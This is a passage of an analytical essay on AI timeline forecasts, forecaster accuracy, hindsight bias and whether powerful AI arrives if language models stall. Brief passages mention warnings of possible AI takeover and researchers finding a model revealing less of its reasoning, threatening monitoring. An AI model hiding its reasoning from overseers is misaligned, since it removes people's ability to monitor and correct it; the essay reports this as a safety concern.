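| December 2025 | about 2030 | about 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes its earlier forecast mainly to new data from METR. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

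Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to estimate the date. One extends the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters now preferred to METR's trend, extends coding uplift, $u$, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the number of months until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder, $u^*$, is

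$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated that $u$ was 2, $u^*$ was 20 and $d$ was 5 months. These values imply about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and give a date of May 2028. If $d$ were 8 months, the date would be mid-2029. The current uplift, $u$, is also uncertain. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 4% and 20%, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold.

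Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the numbers for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters' existing views may have influenced their choices. His colleagues' forecasts also differed from his. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ended in April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

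On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. All of them now expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of theirs, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI's contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate.

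Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. Unlikely things do happen, but a rival model that had given the same speed-up a 40% chance should now get at least ten times as much weight relative to theirs as before. The figure of 1.7 is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were only 1.3 times, the model would look much less wrong.

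As part of its response, the group kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. This is a standard way to update a model, but here the forecast then relies on a small and unusual set of simulations. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues also investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

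### Did the evidence change, or the definitions?

Changes in how the milestones were defined explain little of this movement. Grace and colleagues asked about the same milestone in 2022 and 2023, and the AI Futures Project compared its old and new models on the same milestone, the superhuman coder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was 2031. Eleven months later, he expected essentially the same milestone in 2027.

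Before August 2026, the project's forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing AI down. Since then, all their forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption necessarily gives earlier dates than allowing for a slowdown would, so the newest forecasts are not quite comparable with the old ones.

Some forecasts don't define what they predict. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI. The report normally grades its predictions a year later, but that one will be hard to grade.

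Forecasts of the arrival date have moved earlier since 2020, mostly because AI reached successive levels of ability sooner than forecasters had expected. In December 2025, the forecasters moved their date later, mainly because they had found mistakes in their own model.

A long drift in one direction is a bad sign, even if evidence caused it. Someone who expects to have a shorter timeline next year ought to shorten it now. In symbols, if $p_t$ is the probability that a forecaster gives this year to AI arriving by some fixed date, and $p_{t+1}$ is the probability they will give next year, then

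$$E[p_{t+1}] = p_t$$

where $E$ is the average over everything they might learn in between. A single surprise can move everyone at once, so one large revision proves little. But the surveys and Metaculus have moved a long way towards earlier dates, although the passing of time should push them the other way. Each year without very powerful AI rules out the earliest dates, and so makes the median later if nothing else changes. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the revisions of November 2026. He thinks many people were only catching up with evidence that should have changed their minds months earlier.

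### How did forecasters do over one or two years?

In October 2026 Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened, and found that most, including his own, had been too slow. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

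Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were less accurate than AI experts. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who took their "six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have done well. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by this point.

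*AI 2027* has held up better than most forecasts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The project said the scenario's biggest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The scenario also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Its leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

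*AI 2027* was nearly right about revenue and benchmarks, but it does much worse on how much of a researcher's ordinary work AI can do. Naam compared company data with METR's trend, and the data imply an 80% time horizon less than a hundredth as long as the scenario's.

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, experts and superforecasters both expected the longest 80% time horizon to be about three and a half hours at the end of the year. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

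Someone who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores may still be wrong about the arrival date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on the year's questions. The two groups can agree about test scores while disagreeing about whether higher scores will lead to broad effects outside AI research, and another year of scores will not settle that disagreement.

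### Who still expected a long wait in late 2026?

Forecasts were still far apart in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, saw a possibility of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slowed AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

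Cotra has moved furthest from her earlier forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), published six years after Bio Anchors, she wrote that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Karthik Tadepalli initially accepted METR's findings about Anthropic but grew uneasy about the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches experts in every field as just more AI research. Many people with long timelines think this step depends on collecting data in other fields, and that an AI that is brilliant at AI research might still have to wait for that data. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings give these people no reason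 to change their minds. Tadepalli finds their view plausible but has not settled on it.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that very powerful AI is several decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was closer to his view than to Kokotajlo's. According to Lee, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. AGI here means AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. The panel answered in the spring, before METR's study and most of the year's mathematical results.

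Many sceptics now give dates that would once have sounded recklessly early. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in a 2025 essay that even "long" timelines had become short. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and leading critic of language models, said in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer.

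Forecasters have been wrong about the year far more than about the direction. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected machines to reach human level this century, and AI has moved towards that level since. But the Metaculus median for AGI was 50 years away in 2020 and only seven years away by early 2026. Premise 3 is right that no forecast of the year has been reliable enough to plan around. The premise is weaker for forecasts a year or two ahead, because a reader who took *AI 2027* seriously in 2025 would have been better prepared for late 2026 than one who trusted the superforecasters.

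## What now looks obvious about the past decade, and was it obvious then?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict. Because forecasters have been roughly right about AI's direction, it can seem that anyone could have predicted it. The "distraction" reply gets some of its appeal from that impression. If the last ten years of progress were bound to happen, perhaps the next ten are too, and premise 1 seems likely to be true.

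### What knowing the ending does to judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 and estimate the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different one of these endings had really happened.

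| Ending | Probability from students who heard no ending | Probability from students who heard that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Hearing an ending raised the probability students gave it by 15 to 23 percentage points, although at most one of the four endings could be true. It also changed which details of the account they thought had mattered. When Fischhoff asked other people to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still rated it too likely. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It also affects memory. In a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth the same year, students who had forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union later remembered their forecasts as more accurate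 than they were.

A fair test of what people could have known about AI has to rely on what they wrote at the time. A development was foreseeable if someone predicted it in writing and gave reasons, while other informed people expected something else. Without that disagreement, the forecast might be a truism, such as predicting in 2016 that software would improve. But because informed people disagreed, a development can pass this test and still not have been obvious.

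### The case for computing power

Many people who look back on AI's progress give most of the credit to computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec made that argument in a 1976 essay, "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence", which *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) retells. He noted that intelligence had evolved more or less independently in octopuses and their relatives, birds, whales and dolphins, and primates, which suggested that it did not depend on one delicate design. He estimated that the human optic nerve does the equivalent of ten billion edge-detecting operations a second, over a million times what Stanford's computers could manage. He thought that researchers' attempts to make up that difference with clever programs were a major reason for their disappointing results.

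By 1998 Moravec had a date. MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything* quotes the later paper at length. Between 1960 and 1990, it says, AI researchers mostly worked on machines that ran about one million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS, because funding fell and more groups shared it. Computers got cheaper during those decades, but a typical researcher's machine got no faster. After 1990 the power available to each project doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS in 1998. Moravec thought that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS, which left this many doublings to go:

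$$\log_2\left(\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{500}\right) \approx 17.6$$

Computing power that doubled every year would reach 100 million MIPS by about 2016, and power that doubled every two years would reach it by about 2033. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s, although he noted that knowledgeable people in the chip industry kept explaining why such growth must soon end. He was about right. A top gaming graphics card of 2022 could do nearly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is close to 100 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. His prediction that AGI would arrive in 2010 was much less accurate.

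Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" turned the argument into advice for researchers. Building human knowledge into a program is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains level off, and then a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes it. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He favoured search, in which a program tries out many possibilities, and learning.

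The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went further in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020). He argued that simple neural networks would keep gaining new abilities if developers gave them enough data and computing power, and that this might lead to general intelligence.

By December 2025 some researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were writing about how they had come to believe in the importance of computing power. Albanie, who tests AI systems there, calls his belief the "Compute Theory of Everything". He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computing power beat them, and he walked around a park all afternoon in shock. He thinks engineers have to see this happen in a field they know well before they believe the theory. Some of his colleagues were still publicly sceptical in 2024.

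His colleague Zhengdong Wang took even longer. *AI's Reluctant Believer*, Jackson Dahl's interview with him, summarises Wang's *2025 letter* as a case that it would be stranger for AI progress to slow down than to continue. The letter traces the trend in information processing back 400 years, to the first joint-stock companies, but a trend defined that loosely could fit almost any future. Wang's account of his own views is better evidence. He told Dahl that he used to think AGI would not arrive in his lifetime, and that he changed his mind over five years of setting tests for AI models and watching them do better than he had predicted. If the course of AI had been obvious, a researcher at a leading laboratory should have needed less persuading.

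Wang's *2024 letter* (2024) came out soon after the first reports of disappointing new models. It does not argue that AI progress is inevitable, and the word "inevitably" appears in an aside about which army ought to win in *Star Wars*. Wang writes that if larger pre-training runs are starting to disappoint, some other new ability "will pick up the slack", and he offers this as the reason Altman and Amodei were so confident. He leaves open whether pre-training was flagging at all.

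Wang thinks progress has been steady because researchers choose a measurable target and work at it until they reach it. He thinks Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held because the industry treated it as a goal. Scaling laws, he writes, "were never physical laws we couldn't rewrite to maintain". If he is right, progress will continue as long as enough talented people keep working on it and have funding.

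### Did more computing power keep helping?

Moravec, Sutton and Gwern predicted that more computing power would keep improving AI, and gave reasons. Plenty of informed people disagreed. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, recalls in AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026) that academics at the time regarded working on neural networks as career suicide.

The best evidence of what people thought at the time is the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020. The model was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, remembers "no fanfare and much scoffing". Critics thought it absurd to spend so much for moderate gains on tests in which the model saw only a few examples of a task, or none. The blogger nostalgebraist titled a post "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", and Gwern says this was the consensus.

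Six months later the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected the result. By 2022 people were dismissing it as mere engineering, on the grounds that everybody knew larger models did better. Gwern was a keen supporter of scaling and may exaggerate how foolish his opponents were. But the blog post was written at the time, and its title suggests that the paper was not seen as an obvious success.

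So this development was foreseeable, though only in outline. People could know that more computing power would help without knowing how to use it. Gwern was once interested in having computers design better networks without human experts, which sounds like just what Sutton recommended, but it turned out to be a waste of computing power compared with enlarging a standard model.

### Did anyone expect text prediction to produce general abilities?

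There was an argument for it long before ChatGPT. Predicting text and compressing it are closely related problems, because a program that gives the next word a probability $p$ can store that word in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. To compress an encyclopedia well, a program has to predict its text well, and knowledge of the world makes that easier. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, arguing that doing this well takes intelligence. But his rules strictly limited entrants' computing power, which ruled out the approach that later worked.

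Very few people drew the practical conclusion. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog post, says that five years earlier almost anyone would have thought that acing an advanced high-school biology exam required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 seemed to do it with shallow reasoning and enormous knowledge, and "apparently no one knew" that this was possible. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), still describes the result as a surprise. Earlier landmark systems, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, could each do only the one task it was trained for.

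The idea itself was barely obvious in 2016. Someone could have found Hutter's argument, but it gave no indication that a text predictor would be writing software within a few years.

### Mathematics before office work

*The Future of Employment*, a much-cited 2013 Oxford study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. It put the chance at 98% for bookkeeping clerks and about 5% for mathematicians. By late 2026, AI had helped solve long-open problems in mathematics, while the best models still did not meet Epoch AI's standard when given its staff's everyday work.

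Moravec had come closer in 1998. He compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and record-keeping, in the lowlands, were already under water. He placed chess and theorem proving in the foothills, which the flood had just reached, and physical movement, working with one's hands and dealing with other people on the peaks. Much of the office work that remains involves working out what customers or managers want, which puts it closer to the peaks than Frey and Osborne supposed.

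The reasons became clearer in the 2020s. In 2022 Hassabis said that a problem suits AI if it has a huge number of possible answers to search, a clear goal, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Formal mathematics fits well because a computer can check a proof. That year Gwern named mathematics as a possible surprise. In December 2024 Wang predicted that AI would soon pass every test people could state but fall short on "every capability we struggle to state". He had noticed that OpenAI's o1 was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and code but scored about the same in English literature and composition.

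That same month, the median AI researcher in the survey Todd cites expected AI to need about 30 more years to solve a great open problem in mathematics. Wang's forecast therefore passes the test easily, although he also suggested, half-seriously, that AI might meet every measurable goal in 2025, including dexterous robots.

### Adoption and safety

Economists had good reason to expect businesses to adopt AI slowly. Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, because the factories had to be redesigned around them. When Amodei predicted in October 2024 that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into the next decade, the economist Matt Clancy, though optimistic about AI in general, doubted that new technology would spread so quickly. Amodei's decade isn't over, but so far businesses have behaved more as Clancy expected.

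Adoption lagged behind AI's abilities among firms but not among consumers, and hardly anyone predicted the difference. In 2022 Gwern wrote that the technology giants would be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their best models directly. ChatGPT came out a few months later and reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Gwern now calls that prediction his most important mistake, and says that nobody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT's popularity either.

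People were warning that safety would fall behind before today's language models existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that companies or countries racing to build powerful AI would invest too little in making it safe. Some informed people disagreed. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem so distant that there would be plenty of time to deal with it.

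By September 2026 Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, was warning that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). His colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan had found a worrying decline in how much OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revealed of its reasoning. They thought competition weakened companies' incentive to fix the problem.

Bostrom's argument holds up well, but he did not foresee that the best models would write out part of their reasoning in words people can read. This gives researchers a rare chance to monitor the models, and that chance could be lost. It is also hard to judge how far control lags behind ability, because researchers can score a model's ability at mathematics but have no similar scale for how well anyone can control it.

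### The lesson of chess

Early computer scientists thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, since the only good players they knew were people. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of moves. As Albanie points out, Deep Blue could not have recognised a photograph of a chess piece. Chess supports Sutton's view that computing power beats human expertise, but it also shows that success at a hard task need not mean general intelligence is near.

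Second Thoughts used chess in 2023 to argue that AGI was probably decades away, because people learn what a problem involves partly by solving pieces of it. Self-driving cars did very well in a 2007 contest, but 16 years later they were still failing in new ways, such as driving into wet concrete. Language models had passed many exams, but these all required short answers and no knowledge of a particular workplace. Passing them didn't show that the models could do other kinds of work, just as winning four major tennis tournaments doesn't show that a player could win the Tour de France. Wang similarly notes that some models that could solve hard mathematics problems incorrectly ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

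Some of this argument now looks wrong. Deep Blue could only play chess, but a single language model can now write software, pass exams in dozens of subjects and help to prove theorems. The best models can also complete some software tasks that would take a person a week, far longer than the few minutes Second Thoughts assumed. The point about workplaces has held up better, since models still struggle with jobs that depend on context and judgements no one has written down.

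### Who remembers the failed predictions?

Retrospectives are also misleading because they leave out people who predicted badly. Suppose that 1,000 commentators each predict ten yes-or-no developments by tossing a coin. On average, about one will get all ten right and will seem to have understood AI all along. The others will have little reason to bring up their records. This survivorship bias would be a problem even if everyone's memory were perfect.

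Many confident predictions about AI have been wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Simon and Hinton both believed strongly in AI, but that did not help them predict when any particular job would change.

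In Hyperdimensional's *Dice in the Air*, Dean Ball notes that he correctly predicted, against the conventional wisdom, that AI would progress faster in 2025 than in 2024. His forecast deserves credit, but readers are less likely to hear from people whose equally bold forecasts failed. Gwern's review of his own predictions is more useful because it includes his misses. For example, he expected the largest vision models to become robust to images altered to fool them, and he notes that this remains unproven.

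### What will look obvious in 2036?

Someone looking back from 2036 will face the same temptations, and can already find quotations to support either outcome. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, provided both kinds in one speech in August 2026. 鲍, in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, reports that Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the main reason for the industry's spending and thought it unwise to bet against it. He also admitted that AI revenue could not yet support that spending, and warned of a period when the revenue fails to arrive.

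After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Qian argues in *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start* that companies chose language models because they made a good story. Hassabis doubts that models can reach AGI through text and code alone, without understanding the physical world.

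| Statement from 2026 or earlier | How it would look after ten years of rapid progress | How it would look after a long plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Huang: AGI has arrived | Slightly early | A sales pitch |
| Sekhon: it is unwise to bet against self-improving AI | Common sense | The slogan of a bubble |
| Sekhon: revenue does not yet support the spending | A brief worry | The warning that investors ignored |
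| Qian: the language-model route was probably a mistake | A failure of imagination | An early diagnosis |
| Hassabis: text and code are not enough | Too cautious, unless video and robots made the difference | Plainly true |
| Shah and Dragan: models are revealing less of their reasoning | A warning that came in time, or one that people ignored | Alarm about systems that never became dangerous |

A forecast with a probability attached is harder to reinterpret later. Legg disagrees with Brockman and Huang that AGI is here, but gives a 50% chance that a minimal version will exist by 2028. Neither outcome would prove him right or wrong, so only a long series of such forecasts could show whether his judgement is good. He also helped lead *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 DeepMind report on how AI might develop from AGI to superintelligence. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图：1亿人类水平的AI就是ASI* (2026), the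 report opens with instructions for any AI summarising it, which include checking whether its conclusions have held up over time.

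## Would very powerful AI still arrive if today's methods stalled?

Many researchers, including Hassabis, doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI. Language models were still improving quickly in late 2026, but the doubters may be right. People who say that very powerful AI is coming anyway reply that a stall in language models wouldn't matter much, because researchers would find another method. Their argument concerns only what is technically possible, and governments might still try to stop the research.

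### From the human brain to a machine

The human brain is a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses less power than an old-fashioned light bulb. Unless something in it is beyond the reach of any machine, which few scientists believe, engineers should eventually be able to build something as capable. They can also change a design on purpose, whereas evolution made the brain by blind trial and error. This is good evidence that such a machine will eventually be built, but it doesn't show how soon. The sun is equally good evidence that nuclear fusion can produce energy, and engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s.

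Computing also keeps getting cheaper. One reader of Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay about AI that would learn as the brain does, estimated the cost of matching the computing a human brain does in a lifetime, very roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. It was about $200,000 at the time, and the reader expected it to fall to about $30,000 five years later. Thousands of research groups could then afford to try building such an AI. If computing power were all they lacked, one of them should succeed soon, but the reader thought this reasoning alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of success within ten years.

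In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, the pseudonymous forum writer TsviBT (2023) argues that cheap computing may not be enough, because it brings AGI sooner only if the other ingredients are growing too. He thinks the scarcest ingredient is original thought about what intelligence is. He also does not accept that AGI must be close because nobody can see what is blocking it. The absence of obstacles would not be enough to produce AGI, just as it would not hold up a bridge that nobody had designed to carry weight.

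The last step in the argument is that very many researchers would turn to alternatives if language models failed. This supports the claim that powerful AI would still arrive soon better than the example of the brain does, because more people trying more ideas should raise the chance of success each year. But TsviBT points out that most new researchers are enlarging or adapting existing methods. Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones, however many people are looking. And if language models failed badly enough, investors might stop paying the researchers, as happened in the lean decades that Moravec described.

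### Why Byrnes would not be reassured by a plateau

Byrnes accepts the argument from the brain, but he thinks language models will never become superintelligent, whatever their developers add to them. He would count an AI as AGI if it could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people can already do that. The best models can now complete week-long software tasks, which is well short of that standard.

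Imitating human writing gives language models impressive abilities quickly, but Byrnes expects it to limit them to roughly what people already know. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which contains about 100 million copies of roughly the same small circuit. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain. Byrnes infers that the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories, but none has led to more than a toy simulation.

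Byrnes thinks the discovery would be extremely dangerous because so little work would remain after it. He guesses that an AI of this kind could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he puts the estimate in *AI 2027* at millions. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could build such an AI. A plateau in language models could therefore make things worse, by leading people to relax while the real danger developed elsewhere. He has written that ten or twenty years would be long enough for the discovery, but that nobody knows when it will come.

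Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that the cortex is so different. One cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how it works. Another suspects that the cortex and language models both build a predictive model of the world, so AGI might be a language model with some extra parts. A third thinks Byrnes's argument is a reason to doubt that AGI will come soon. Neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the cortex's algorithm, so if language models fail, this reader sees no particular reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years.

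Part of the essay is also out of date. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved despite a $1 million prize, to show that a valuable discovery can stay hidden for a long time. It was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. The proof makes it harder to believe his prediction that language models would help to find the new algorithm only in the way that earlier research tools such as Google had. That year's new mathematics also went beyond what a model could have copied from people.

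In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) repeated in December that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. Earlier that year he had said he regretted using the word "plateau". He now compares language models to chess programs, which keep getting better at chess without getting any better at running the world. This comparison makes his view clearer but harder to test, since no result in mathematics could refute it, although an AI that built a large company on its own would.

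### How soon might a new idea come?

Sceptics think AGI needs a new paradigm, a basic approach as different from today's as language models were from earlier ones. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if they are right, AGI isn't safely far away. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Nine years have passed without an equally important invention, so he expects the next one in about nine more. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance that large to take another 16 years.

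A simple version of the law reproduces his figures. If $t$ years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than another $x$ years is

$$P(\text{wait} > x) = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

There is a 25% chance that the wait will be three years or less if $t = 9$, and about five years or less if $t = 16$. Alexander points out that five years is about as long as many believers in language models think AGI will take. He thinks the wait could well be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI will increasingly help them. A new approach also wouldn't need the five years that separated the transformer from ChatGPT, because most of that time went on scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

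Alexander's formula also gives a 23% chance of waiting more than 30 years for an advance like the transformer, and a 35% chance for one like deep learning, though he emphasises the shorter waits.

The rule also depends on which advances one counts. On Alexander's list, the advance before deep learning is the multi-layer network of 1967. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected the next advance in about 1985, 25 years too early. But the list omits backpropagation, the method that made such networks practical to train, which became popular in 1986. If backpropagation is included, the forecast is off by only about a year. Even someone who correctly forecast the next big advance would not know whether it was the one needed for AGI.

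Alexander's second argument does not depend on Lindy's law. He thinks AI companies have little reason to gamble on new approaches while language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, companies would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume where it left off. This is how reinforcement learning took over when pre-training disappointed. But reinforcement learning was an addition to language models, and Byrnes thinks no addition will be enough. If he is right, the proposals that companies have ready may all be of the wrong kind.

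### What is still missing?

Most lists of what language models lack include continual learning near the top. A new employee gets better at the job every week, but a language model normally stops learning when its developer finishes training it. It can consult notes and earlier conversations, but its network stays the same until the next version. Learning on the job would not help much if it were slow. If a person picks up a task after five or ten demonstrations, an AI that learned 100 times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000.

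People also learn from far less data than AI models do. Wilkins reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (August 2026) that babies still learned language much faster and more efficiently than language models. TsviBT thinks this reflects a difference in understanding. If a person talks sensibly about a mathematical object, we can usually assume they would recognise it in an unfamiliar setting. That assumption isn't safe for a model, because it may have learned to talk sensibly from a vast number of examples.

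Ryan Greenblatt pressed TsviBT to name things that AI would not soon be able to do. TsviBT answered that it would not invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on its own, or match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. By late 2026 the first two predictions looked much less secure. AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a kind of algorithm that the hypothesis ruled out. But solving a famous problem is not quite the same as inventing a fruitful concept, and on Epoch AI's research tasks the models mostly reused existing ideas. The gap in data efficiency remains.

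Developers may not have to close every gap, because they can work around some. They release new models every few months, a slow substitute for continual learning. Where a computer can check the answers, reinforcement learning makes up for some of the inefficiency. Neither method helps much with jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge. AI that couldn't learn such jobs might still replace many office workers, but it would fall short of matching top experts across nearly all cognitive work.

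### Fusion power and lucky accidents

The economist John Quiggin doubts that superhuman AI is close. The subtitle of his *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which has been predicted to be 20 years away for decades. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who assumes that superhuman AI must be imminent because it is possible. Many of the promises made about AI also resemble those made about fusion. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025), a longtime supporter of fusion, recognises the assurance that utopia is one more round of investment away. But AI's record is now much better than fusion's. Forecasts of AGI have mostly moved earlier, and companies already earn tens of billions of dollars from AI that falls short of it.

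Quiggin's more detailed argument is about money. Most of the October essay is a book review that he first posted in 2005 as *Singularity draft review*. It asks what happens to spending on computing as the price falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If $\varepsilon$ stays constant, total spending $S$ changes with the price $P$ as

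$$S \propto P^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

If the price halves, spending rises by about 41% when $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 and falls by about 29% when it is 0.5. In late November, Quiggin (2026) applied this to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. In one outcome, superintelligent agents would make AI grow until it took over the economy. In the other, AI might transform coding and mathematics but leave other fields largely unaffected, in which case the data-centre boom would end and investors would lose most of their money. He found the second slightly more plausible but thought nobody could be sure.

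A crash of that kind would weaken the case that very powerful AI is coming soon, because AI revenue and investment pay for both the computing and the researchers. It would do little to weaken the case that such AI will arrive eventually, since people would still know how to make the chips. Even in 2005, when he was unconvinced by talk of superhuman AI, Quiggin thought a small chance of extremely rapid growth was worth planning for.

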